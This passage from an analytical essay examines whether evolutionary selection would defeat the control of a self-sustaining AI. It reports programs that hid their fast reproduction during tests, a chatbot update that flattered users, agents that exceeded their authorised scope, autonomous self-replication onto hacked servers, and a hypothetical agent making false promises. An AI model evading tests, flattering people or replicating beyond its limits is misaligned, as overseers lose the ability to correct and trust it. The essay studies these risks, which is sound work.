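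Petillo's second premise, meant to rule this out, is that an AI kept below the limit couldn't do anything important enough to avert disaster, such as stopping somebody else from building a more capable and less cautious AI. That could well be true in a competitive world, but it depends on what other people build. If they agreed not to exceed the limit, the limited AI might remain useful and safe. Petillo regards both premises as factual claims and says he isn't sure what would prove them.

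### Which effects escape correction?

Ellen ends his account by inferring that evolution "selects for the uncorrectable human-lethal effects", because a lethal effect that the controller corrects can't help the AI's code to persist or spread. This inference seems to make the scaling argument unnecessary.

The first part is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on further conditions. Selection spreads an uncorrected effect only if the variant that causes it can persist or pass to other parts, and the effect, or something linked to it, helps the variant do so. The variant must also arise soon enough to matter.

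Suppose a pipe in a chip factory cracks and leaks a toxic solvent that no sensor can detect. The leak is lethal and uncorrected, but the next pipe won't inherit the crack, and losing solvent doesn't help the factory. Now suppose another factory switches to a cheaper solvent that is just as toxic and hard to detect. That factory saves money and grows faster, and other factories copy its settings. The second solvent meets all of Ellen's conditions and is a realistic danger.

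Selection can also favour variants that escape correction without being harmful. Regular mowing favours daisies and other low-growing plants because the blades pass over them, but the lawn stays short. Variants that escape correction are dangerous only if the AI's corrections miss what hurts people. An AI that checks for particular chemicals will miss new ones, but it is less likely to miss harmful ones if it also checks whether people are healthy.

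If people started dying and one of 10,000 factories was responsible, the AI could find it by shutting down half of the suspects at a time. This would take at most 14 rounds and wouldn't require understanding the chemistry. But if the poison took ten years to show its effects, the search might take 140 years. And if every factory contributed a little, there would be no single source to find. Ellen's inference is therefore most convincing when the harm is slow and comes from many sources.

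He could also argue from the number of variants, which he expects to far exceed quadrillions. If a quadrillion variants arise, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being lethal, uncorrectable and good at spreading, we should expect about 1,000 such variants. If the chance is one in a hundred billion billion, we should expect about 0.00001. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, and an AI that chose its designs carefully could lower it.

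### Could any mind succeed?

A commenter, Mitchell, questioned whether the theory shows that control is impossible. He summarised the theory in two claims. First, evolutionary feedback necessarily overwhelms any control system that produces its own parts. Second, a learning system that modifies itself can't guarantee anything about its future decisions. Ellen approved of the paraphrase.

Mitchell objected that success seemed to him "just contingent", because some minds would succeed in managing some worlds and others would fail. He was sure one could describe simple imaginary worlds in which both claims were false. He asked what feature of the real world would make control intractable for every possible mind, however good its theories and its ability to monitor and intervene.

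Ellen replied that control and evolution both work through feedback, but evolution works across a much larger range of effects. A controller has a limited number of sensors and signals, whereas selection can act on any physical effect that helps a part to persist. He also thinks that as a system gains components, it can control a smaller share of its own effects. He said that anyone trying to refute this would first have to show that the machinery could adequately model the selection acting on it.

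This explains why control might fail, but it doesn't answer Mitchell. Someone who mows a lawn controls a tiny share of the effects of grass and doesn't have to model plant evolution. Safety likewise depends on whether the AI controls the effects that decide whether people live. Ellen also reverses the burden of proof, which falls on anyone who claims that every such AI must fail. Another reader of the exchange concluded that Ellen had asserted more than he had proved.

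The first row of the table describes one of Mitchell's imaginary worlds, so limited control and selection do not logically entail failure. That matters because Landry has described the limits-of-control part as "based on just logic, and not physics". But imaginary worlds do not show that the problem is tractable in this one, because real machinery might have properties that make control hopeless. When a critic said that the arguments showed at best that safety was unsolvable in practice, Ellen replied that this would be reason enough to do everything possible to prevent such AI. He is right, but showing that safety is unsolvable in practice would take evidence about real machinery.

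Petillo gives a shorter argument for the conclusion: if an AI is learning, it is changing; if it is changing, it is evolving; and if it is evolving, nobody can predict or control it. The first claim is true by definition. The second is true only if there are variants that persist and spread at different rates, and learning can change a system without creating any. The third is essentially step 5, so it can't be used to prove that step.

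The model also helps with the objection that Ellen's argument would rule out every stable goal except survival. If dropping a goal gives a part no advantage, s is zero, and removing just 1% of the altered parts per cycle keeps them at about 0.01%. Whether a goal can last therefore depends on how much it slows growth. An AI that loses 0.1% of its growth by protecting people can keep that goal much more easily than one that loses 30%.

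A commenter on *Designing for Perpetual Control* pointed out that humanity also never stops learning, so the same reasoning seems to apply to us. The commenter added that more intelligence brings both greater risks and more power to deal with them, and that nobody knows how the two balance. Petillo's answer is again that people, unlike self-sufficient machines, depend on the living world. One of his critics noted that building AI would be worse than not building it only if humanity's dependence on nature was strong enough to prevent disaster and the AI's values and security were not. The critic found neither claim obvious.

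Petillo replied that the theory could be true even if humanity destroyed itself without AI. He also agreed that it matters how strong the AI's values are compared with the forces acting against them. He wanted people to investigate that balance rigorously, including how it changes with complexity, instead of assuming the answer.

### The missing proof

Nobody appears to have published a formal proof of step 5. In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo said that someone else was working on one and that it would have to establish where the important trade-offs balance. He also said that the claim that complexity outpaces control depended on mathematics he didn't understand well enough to write about.

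Ellen preferred to explain the premises before any formal reasoning, and mentioned three long calls with Linsefors and Sandberg. That order is sensible, because a formally valid proof can still rest on false premises. But it doesn't prevent anyone from publishing the proof, which would let people who doubt the premises see exactly where they are used.

Landry's appeal to a result like Rice's theorem comes closest to a derivation in that discussion. He argued that the result applies to a general AI because nobody can predict what the AI will learn. But an AI that chooses which parts to build can reject any it doesn't understand. It would lose some useful parts, and the result doesn't determine whether that loss would be too great.

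Before its workshop in June 2025, Horizon Omega listed two relevant papers as forthcoming, one by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron on the limits of control, and one by Richard Everheart on a logical framework for alignment. Neither appears to have come out, and in May 2026 the workshop's page still had no summaries, slides or papers from the event. *Limits to Control*, the field's page, listed impossibility theorems among its aims in July 2025. The plan was to derive a contradiction between long-term safety and the claim that AI converges on unsafe effects, but that would first require proving the convergence.

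Some formal results about limited control exist. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) presents theorems about whether developers can stop people from using prompts to extract undesirable information from an AI system. It claims they apply to any system that contains such information, including a future superintelligence. The theorems could be useful evidence about how much control is available, but step 5 also requires a result about how strongly selection pushes against that control. In the model's terms, someone would have to set an upper limit on c and a lower limit on s that held for every self-sustaining AI, and then show that s was larger for some variant capable of killing everyone.

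## Is there evidence that selection defeats imposed constraints?

Selection can defeat a constraint that never changes. When a hospital relies on one antibiotic, resistant bacteria survive and multiply, and the drug gradually stops working. Step 5 of Petillo's argument claims that selection must also defeat an AI that notices such changes and responds to them. No AI yet maintains and reproduces its own hardware, so nobody has observed such a case. The evidence comes from partial versions of it, in evolving computer programs, in animal bodies, and in AI models that people train, choose and copy.

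### Programs that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, tried to stop a population of evolving programs from getting better at reproducing. The programs copied themselves with occasional mutations, and those that performed certain tasks ran faster and so multiplied faster. Ofria wanted to study how the programs withstood harmful mutations, and faster copying would have distorted his results. So he had the system pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

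The programs' rate of copying stayed level at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They looked harmless in the test but multiplied faster everywhere else. Mutants that happened to react to the test inputs survived and other fast mutants didn't, so this took no intelligence or planning.

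Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the rate of copying still rose, because some programs now performed the useful tasks only sometimes. A program that performs a task half the time has an even chance of looking slow in the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any running program that would have outbred its ancestors.

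Testing each mutant more often would have helped only up to a point. A program that performs the task half the time would escape detection in ten independent tests about once in 1,024 tries. One that performs it 1% of the time would escape about 90% of the time, but it would gain very little from the task. Stricter tests therefore slow selection without stopping it, because smaller advantages take longer to spread.

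The experiment supports Ellen's claim that selection finds whatever a controller fails to correct. Selection got past Ofria's checks twice, in a small world that he had set up himself and could inspect completely. Those two checks relied on how a program behaved in a test. His last check worked because it measured reproduction itself, which no program could hide and still benefit from. An AI could likewise record which designs were spreading through its factories without having to understand why.

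It would have a harder job than Ofria, though. He could pause his world at any time, and he worked from outside it, where the programs couldn't alter his methods. His solution also blocked every improvement in copying, including useful ones. An AI that refused all faster-growing designs might be safe from this kind of drift but would struggle to repair or expand its machinery.

The same collection includes similar cases. Researchers used evolution to repair faulty software and limited how much processor time the evolving programs could use, and some programs evolved to sleep forever, which used none. Another program deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which it and all its rivals received perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers fixed these problems by changing the scoring or forbidding the behaviour. In another case, physicists used evolution to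 look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms in the same place. They corrected their model, but evolution then produced a solution that broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

These stories can't be used to estimate how often constraints fail. The editors chose 32 of them from about 90 submissions because they were surprising, and people are unlikely to submit anecdotes about constraints that worked.

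### Do large animals get more cancer?

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo compares growth-seeking parts of an AI to cancer cells but leaves open which would be easier to suppress. Animal bodies offer some evidence on the related question of whether correction can keep up as a system gets larger.

The body restrains its cells with its immune system and with genes that stop damaged cells from dividing. If every cell had the same small chance of starting a cancer, animals with more cells would get cancer much more often. If a person had a 20% chance of dying of cancer, an elephant, which weighs about as much as 60 people, would have a 0.8⁶⁰ chance of not dying of it, or about 1 in 650,000.

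They don't. In 2015, Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated from zoo records that about 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11% to 25% of people. Elephants have at least 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or destroy themselves, where people have one. Elephant cells also destroyed themselves more readily than human cells when the researchers damaged their DNA. (Most of the extra copies are incomplete, and biologists still disagree about how much they contribute.)

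The puzzle of why large animals don't get far more cancer is called Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. Studies comparing many species have disagreed about whether size affects cancer risk at all. Orsolya Vincze and colleagues (2022) examined records of more than 110,000 zoo mammals from 191 species and found that the risk of dying of cancer was largely unrelated to body mass. Zachary Compton and colleagues (2024) used some 16,000 post-mortem records from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians, and found that tumours were more common in larger species, although for malignant tumours this was true only after they controlled for gestation length. George Butler and colleagues (2025) compared 263 species and also found more cancer in larger ones. But birds and mammals whose ancestors had evolved large bodies unusually quickly tended to have fewer malignant tumours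 than expected for their size.

These studies used different animals and different measures of cancer, and many species contributed only a few dozen bodies, so the disagreement isn't surprising. It also matters less here than it may seem, because even the studies that found an effect of size found one far smaller than would be expected from the number of cells. Correction in large animals has therefore roughly kept pace with a huge increase in the number of cells that could go wrong. This is good evidence against any general law that a bigger system of evolving parts must lose control of them, and Petillo's claim that complexity outgrows control is close to such a law.

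Defenders of the theory could point out that the elephant's defences evolved rather than being designed. Elephants with weaker defences died younger and left fewer calves, so over millions of years elephants became better at suppressing selection among their own cells. A single AI that ran the whole world would have no population of rivals to learn from, so it would have to work out its defences in advance or survive its first failures.

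Reproduction also resets the process, because each calf grows from a single fertilised egg and a tumour's adaptations are normally lost when it kills its host. Cancer cells that escape this reset can last a very long time. A contagious tumour that began in one dog several thousand years ago still spreads between dogs all over the world. The evidence from elephants therefore covers one lifetime, about 60 or 70 years, and not the centuries that Landry and Ellen consider. An AI could copy the reset by periodically rebuilding itself from a stored design, but it would lose much of what it had learned in the meantime.

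The body often fails to stop cancer. A 5% death rate from cancer is impressively low for elephants, but a 5% failure rate would be alarming for the only machine in charge of the Earth.

### Traits that get past a filter

AI models can inherit traits that nobody meant to pass on when people train them on the output of older models, as is increasingly common. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls. They asked it to continue sequences of numbers, discarded any answers that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and trained a second model on 10,000 of the rest. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before the training.

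The filter worked as intended, but the student still acquired the trait. This is a good example of the limits of control, since a check on the content of the data could not detect how the data would change the student. In these experiments, the trait passed on only when teacher and student started from the same base model or from models that behaved very similarly. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if both models start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student away from what the teacher learned, which helps to explain this pattern.

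Later work suggests that the teacher and student don't always need to share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that the effect is most consistent between models derived from the same one, but also reports transfer between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that teacher and student need not share their starting weights, training data, size or design. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model. So it's still unclear how widespread the problem is.

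An evolving system has to pass traits on many times. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a preference survives being passed repeatedly from model to model. They trained a model to prefer owls, had it produce numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. That copy then produced the numbers used to train the next, and so on for ten generations. They asked each model questions that invited it to choose an animal. The models trained directly to prefer owls mentioned them in every answer, the first generation trained on numbers in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

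After the first generation, the rate fell by an average of about 10% of its value at each step. Vo and colleagues can't tell whether this slow decay would eventually stop. They also chose two of their three lines because the first model's output passed the filter unusually well. In a further line, the teacher answered mostly in words, the filter removed nearly everything, and the trait died out. They cite a similar experiment by Roe and colleagues, in which seven traits mostly held steady or faded over repeated rounds of training. In the rare cases where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

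These experiments show inheritance without selection. Variants of the model didn't compete, and liking owls brought no advantage, so nothing countered the decay. A trait that made developers more likely to use a model's output might behave differently. Someone could test this by training several students in each generation and letting the most popular one teach the next, with a filter in place throughout. That would be much closer to the joint claim than any published experiment.

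The experiment by Vo and colleagues also shows how a trait can escape a check on behaviour. The models normally run with a default instruction from their developer. When the researchers removed it, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the direction of the teachers'. Adding a tenth-generation student's shift to the untreated model made that model mention owls, even without the default instruction. Someone who tested the students only without that instruction would have passed them, much as Ofria's first test passed his programs, though selection played no part here.

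### A chatbot that flattered its users

People select which AI models to release, and in April 2025 this process let through a bad one. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that praised terrible ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

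In this case selection by user approval did overcome a constraint, and people restored it within days. Boudry and Friederich could fairly cite this as support for their view that AI stays domesticated as long as people decide which models to copy. But correction was easy because the flattery was blatant enough for millions of people to notice and OpenAI still had the previous version. A model that flattered people a little less might have stayed in use.

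OpenAI next tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, when it replaced the model with GPT-5. Many users protested that they missed it, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. The protests delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months, until February 2026. This was close to Hendrycks's example of an AI too charming to delete. OpenAI was still able to remove the model, although a company with less money or stronger competitors might have found it harder to refuse its users.

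### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Selection would be much harder for people to direct if AI systems could reproduce without them. *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures how close they are to doing this. It divides the task into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there without people regaining control. It has 20 families of tests, most of them simplified or simulated. When the institute introduced it in 2025, the best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 families.

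Models have improved quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results on 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The top scores were 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for installing a copy and 70% for keeping it running. Even a model with all four top scores would complete the whole sequence only about 22% of the time, if the steps were independent. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would also have to avoid detection.

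In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole sequence at once. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they instructed models to break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a language model on it.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
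| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused, which GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82 attempts. These models had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed Qwen, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. Qwen models could copy themselves, and the best of them did so in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, a Qwen model given a single instruction spread through a chain of three further machines in under three hours, with no human help.

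Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". The researchers had deliberately made the servers vulnerable, and nobody was defending them. O'Reilly added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be easy to notice. Air and colleagues accept most of this and think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are both badly protected and powerful enough to run the model.

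Whether copies would spread depends on how many successors each one leaves before somebody removes it. The Qwen model had a 6% success rate on the third machine of another chain. At that rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts to leave one successor. Air and colleagues say that each replication takes up to an hour and that companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make about 240 attempts in that time and leave about 14 successors. But this assumes an unlimited supply of servers as weak as the ones in the test. On well-monitored networks, copies could easily leave fewer than one successor each on average, and they would then die out.

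The tests also don't show that the copies evolved. The copies carried the same weights and instructions. They differed in small ways, such as how each installation was set up, but nobody checked whether these differences helped a copy to spread, and the experiments were too short to show selection. They also measured what models can do when told to replicate. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute has seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests. In several incidents in 2026, including one that the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes, AI agents exceeded the scope their operators had authorised, but these were failures of constraints and not cases of evolution.

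Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they considered had conflicting results. The review covered only systems available up to mid-2025, so its rating doesn't reflect the jump in the table. But many of its criticisms also apply to newer tests, since a model's success in an artificial setting may be weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

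Every copy in these experiments also ran on a computer that people had built, powered and repaired. Lehman and colleagues noted in 2018 that engineers had not yet built robots that could reliably reproduce themselves, and copying software between servers doesn't change that. The variants that matter most to Ellen, those in hardware that builds its own replacements, don't exist yet. Uuk and colleagues warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly. A full test of Ellen's argument certainly has this problem, because it would require building the kind of hardware he opposes.

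## How general must an AI be for the arguments to apply?

The influenza virus evolves constantly but can do little except replicate. A released copy of GPT-4 could draft contracts and sonnets, but using it did not change its weights. So evolving and being able to do many things are separate properties. Landry, Ellen and Petillo still warn about *general* AI in particular, because generality affects both of their arguments in less obvious ways.

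Generality makes control harder by widening the range of a system's inputs and outputs. A chess engine may face any of more than 10⁴⁰ positions, far too many to check, but it can only pick a legal move, so nobody has to predict the move to know that it won't cause physical harm. A general AI also faces a huge range of inputs, but its responses may include designing a chemical plant or hiring people to run one. By Ashby's law, more kinds of disturbance call for more kinds of response. The chess example suggests that the range of effects matters even more, because a system with few possible effects can be safe however varied its inputs are.

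The parts of generality that matter for the evolution argument are learning, which supplies new variants, and self-maintenance, which passes them on. Without either, selection could not act inside the AI, however broad the AI's knowledge.

### Three properties in one word

"General" can therefore mean that a system handles a wide range of tasks, that it keeps learning after its developers release it, or that it can maintain and reproduce its own hardware. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, describes a population of AIs as physically self-sufficient if the AIs and their machinery could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. Like Ellen's fully autonomous AI, they would have to run the whole chain of production, and perhaps also prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

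An AI might be able to do all the work needed to sustain itself and still fail Cotra's test of self-sufficiency because people had never given it robots. A file of weights on a disk can have broad abilities, but self-sufficiency also requires an industry.

Four kinds of system show how the properties come apart. The last column uses the steps of Petillo's argument.

| System | Many tasks? | Learns in use? | Makes its own hardware? | Steps it meets |
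|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | Step 1 (incomplete control), but harmlessly |
| Language model with fixed weights | Yes | Only within a conversation | No | Step 1 |
| Agent that learns in use | Yes | Yes | No | Step 1, and steps 2 to 4 (unforeseen effects, growth-oriented parts, selection) in software only |
| Self-reproducing industry | In practice, yes | Yes | Yes | Steps 1 and 2, probably 3 and 4, and 7 (incompatible needs) if Ellen is right about hardware |

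Step 5, the claim that selection outruns control, is missing because nobody can settle it by sorting systems into kinds.

The agent that learns in use is the most interesting case. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a customer service agent, and each keeps notes on what works. One copy finds that customers stop complaining if it promises them a refund, whether or not they will get one. Every week, a program takes the notes of the agents with the fewest complaints and copies them to all the others, so the habit spreads. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, even though the agents don't make their own hardware.

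So selection can work against an assigned goal long before an AI is physically self-sufficient. It favours whatever gets the notes copied, which here is customers' silence. It doesn't favour the needs of silicon, because false promises don't affect which chips get built. An agent like this could do a lot of damage without moving us any closer to the end of biological life that Petillo predicts.

A self-sufficient AI that reproduced itself through industry would need broad abilities in practice, because making chips involves thousands of different jobs. Self-reproduction doesn't require breadth by definition, since bacteria reproduce and can do little else.

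### Petillo's four sources of uncertainty

Petillo explains why he thinks a general AI is so hard to control by listing four things that a controller can't foresee:

1. The AI learns, so nobody knows in advance what it will learn.
2. It works in an open-ended range of new environments, so nobody knows which circumstances it will meet.
3. It has many components, and each learns different things in different places.
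4. The components affect one another and their surroundings, and those effects come back to change the components.

The factories that hoard spare parts can illustrate all four. One factory learns to hoard because of a flood that nobody had planned for. Other factories, which had no flood, learn to order parts at the last minute. The hoarding then causes a shortage, which gives every factory a reason to hoard.

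Only learning and open-ended environments are closely related to generality. Power grids and banking systems have many components that affect one another, and they were hard to control before language models existed. A general AI would have the familiar difficulties of large systems, and its components would also keep changing what they do.

Petillo says that feedback magnifies every other kind of uncertainty, but this depends on its strength. Suppose that each extra part hoarded by one factory leads the others to hoard g more in response. An initial order for one extra part then leads to a total of

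1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g),

as long as g is less than 1. If g is 0.5, the total is two parts, and if g is 0.9, it is ten. Only if g reaches 1 does hoarding grow until the parts run out. A designer who can't predict the next flood may still be able to keep g low, for example by limiting how many parts any factory can order in a week.

Petillo also argues that whatever a control system can't predict is "functionally random" to it, and that this gives selection plenty to act on. But controllers can often correct what they couldn't predict, as the James Webb telescope's operators do. The four sources therefore show that a general AI would need constant correction, but not that the correction would fail.

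### Why Ellen prefers "fully autonomous AI"

In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen replaces "general AI" with "fully autonomous AI" because "general AI" sets no minimum level of generality. Under the new term, a system is general enough for his argument if it can keep itself going without people. A frozen AI under human guard doesn't count, because an AI that has stopped learning isn't fully autonomous by his definition. He also excludes an AI that has gone off into space, because he argues that a system introduced on Earth would go on using Earth's resources.

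The narrower term makes the theory clearer. Its definition includes learning and self-maintenance, so Ellen doesn't have to argue for them. But his argument doesn't cover an AI that falls slightly short of the definition, so anyone deciding whether to build a particular system first has to find out whether it, or its successors, would qualify.

He tries to close this gap by arguing that developers can't give an AI full autonomy and also reliably constrain it. In how easy they are to predict, programs range from one that returns its input unchanged to a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text into a string of characters so irregularly that changing one letter changes the whole string. The only way to find out what a hash function will produce is to run it. Most programs are somewhere in between, or "hashy" to some extent, as Ellen puts it. He thinks an AI adapting to a messy world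 must be quite hashy, because its behavior has to depend on details that nobody can list beforehand.

Developers could instead restrict an AI to functions whose outputs change predictably with their inputs. In the linear function y = 3x, for example, adding 2 to x always adds 6 to y. But Ellen suspects that an AI this constrained would be so bad at learning that it "would not reach full autonomy in the first place". If he is right, nobody can get around his argument by building a fully autonomous AI with reliable limits, because the limits would prevent full autonomy.

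One of his readers found this sensible as an intuition but asked where the trade-off lies. A limit can exist without coming at a level that matters. The speed of light limits how fast an aircraft can fly, for example, but aircraft fly far too slowly for it to affect them in practice. Ellen's argument requires that constraints stop being reliable before an AI can look after itself, and he hasn't located either point.

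The choice is also less stark than the comparison with linear functions implies. Engineers can build a neural network f so that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

for any inputs x and y, where L is a fixed number. A small change in the input can then cause only a limited change in the output, but the function can still be full of bends and curves. Making L smaller usually costs some accuracy, so developers can choose how much to give up. Such a bound is still a long way from a promise that nobody will get hurt, because a small change in an output can have large effects in the world.

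The same reader suggested constraining only an unchanging core, which would hold the AI's intelligence and goals and direct machines that were adaptable but not autonomous. Ellen objects that the core would have to keep learning about a changing world, which would make it a fully autonomous AI that needed its own controller, and so on without end. But learning facts needn't change the principles that a system applies to them, just as a judge can hear new cases without changing the law. The reader admitted that the proposal assumes an AI can learn while its core and goals stay fixed, and asked whether anybody had a strong refutation.

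### Robots, puppet-masters and psychohistorians

Petillo thinks people underestimate the difficulty because they picture the wrong kind of machine. Some picture a clever robot and tend to think that if it disliked us, it would leave for space because it would have little reason to fight over one planet. Others picture a puppet-master directing swarms of machines and factories, and expect it to use the Earth's resources wherever the return justifies the effort. The puppet-master worries about outside enemies but hardly at all about its own machines, because it designed them.

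His third picture is the *psychohistorian*, after the character in Asimov's novels who steers a civilisation with a few well-placed nudges. But in Petillo's version, the psychohistorian's models are often badly wrong, its nudges are too weak to keep events on course, and stronger interventions have even more side effects. He allows that limited AIs might resemble robots or puppet-masters, but contends that a self-sufficient AI must resemble the psychohistorian, because such an AI consists of a whole ecosystem of machines.

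But it could be a puppet-master in some respects and a psychohistorian in others. An AI that can only nudge the weather may still be able to shut down any of its factories immediately. Whether it can control its own parts this way depends on how much they learn for themselves, so Petillo's "must" depends on continued learning at least as much as on size.

Petillo makes a related contrast between two ways of looking at control. In *wide-to-narrow* control, a designer understands a subject, chooses a goal and builds something to reach it, and any departure from that goal is an error. Keeping jets from crashing is an example. In *narrow-to-wide* control, a designer sees only a small part of the world and builds something with far-reaching effects, some of which change what the designer wants next. Petillo's example is the plough, which produced more food and so helped to bring about dense populations,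 rich elites and large-scale wars. These then created demand for further inventions.

A critic asked Petillo about a household robot that puts a chair in its place. Petillo readily agreed that it could do this with a low failure rate. He is concerned about the robot learning how to place chairs, which changes part of how it thinks, or inventing a better chair and putting it on the market, which changes the world it works in.

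An invention can have enormous unplanned effects without being general, as the plough did, though it could not even move by itself. Generality matters because one system could cause many such changes at once, and because those changes could alter the system that is supposed to manage them. A household robot that learns to place chairs has probably not changed enough to worry anyone. By this reasoning, the danger grows with how much an AI learns and how much it affects, and has no obvious starting point.

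### Many narrow systems linked together

Perhaps people could get the benefits of a general AI without building one. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many separate systems each do a limited job. A translation service, for example, translates a text and then stops. It may need to know a lot of chemistry and history to translate well, but this knowledge gives it no use for a factory. The collection of services is general as a whole, and one of its services is developing new ones. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

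Drexler also separates learning from doing. The translator doesn't have to contain the algorithm that trained it. Developers of self-driving cars can likewise collect the experience of a whole fleet, train a better version in one place and test it before release. This separates the combination Ellen relies on, because the deployed systems stay fixed and the learning happens where people can inspect the results. Drexler concludes that AI agents that keep transforming themselves are optional, since a collection of services could do anything people wanted from such agents.

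That would help with the four sources of uncertainty, but it wouldn't remove selection, because developers keep the services that customers choose and drop the rest. Drexler himself suggests studying how evolutionary pressures might lead to "perverse strategic behavior" in systems that don't look like agents.

The services could include mining, chip-making, repairing robots and developing new services, with no people working in any of them. Each service would still be narrow, but together they would learn, maintain themselves and reproduce, which is all that Ellen's definition requires. He treats a fully autonomous AI as a population of parts, so his argument changes little if a company sells the parts as ten thousand products instead of one. Drexler's design is a good defence against Ellen's argument only while people, or tests that they trust, check what the services learn before it is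 used.

According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them general by itself. The agents might work together as people in a company do, or trade in markets where prices coordinate them. In either case, the group could have abilities that no member has, even if nobody intended it to.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises Drexler's report for neglecting foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers adapt to many purposes. Thousands of services may now share one model instead of each having its own. Sharing a model probably leaves less variation between services for selection to act on, but it also means that a flaw in the model affects all of them at once.

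### A threshold or a matter of degree?

Petillo writes that all AI beyond a certain capability is unsafe, which implies a threshold, but the two arguments don't seem to share one. The theorems about undecidable programs already apply to a laptop with enough memory, while the difficulty of managing an AI's effects increases gradually with what it can do. Selection can act on very simple systems.

Physical self-sufficiency comes closest to a real threshold. If an industry makes 99 replacements for every 100 parts that wear out, it shrinks to 37% of its size after 100 generations, but if it makes 101, it grows to 2.7 times its size. An industry that can make everything except one essential valve stops when it runs out of valves. A gradual increase in automation can therefore abruptly change whether the machinery lasts.

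Cotra divides the way there into stages. In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, she asks how much of an industry's output would disappear if the people did, and how much would disappear if the AIs did. Call these shares h and a. At present h is 100% in every major sector, since tractors don't farm by themselves. She calls the point where h first falls below 100% *adequacy*. *Parity* comes when a is greater than h, so that losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, h is below zero, and output would rise if the people left. (The two shares needn't add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farmers would lose most of their harvest without machines, and the machines would harvest nothing without farmers.)

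These stages help show when different parts of the theory would start to apply. Ellen's fully autonomous AI needs adequacy in producing AI hardware, since it has to keep going without people, however slowly. But Landry's claim that people would have nothing to offer the machines requires something close to supremacy. Between these two stages, machines could survive alone but would do better with human help. Selection would then favour variants that kept useful people alive and working, though not necessarily free or comfortable. Cotra thinks supremacy in AI production lies well beyond self-sufficiency, so this period could be important. Petillo's step from incompatible needs to extinction would be weaker during it.

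An AI below the threshold could still be dangerous. Cotra points out that AIs would need to be self-sufficient to survive after killing everyone, but that they might take over the world while still relying on people for physical work.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

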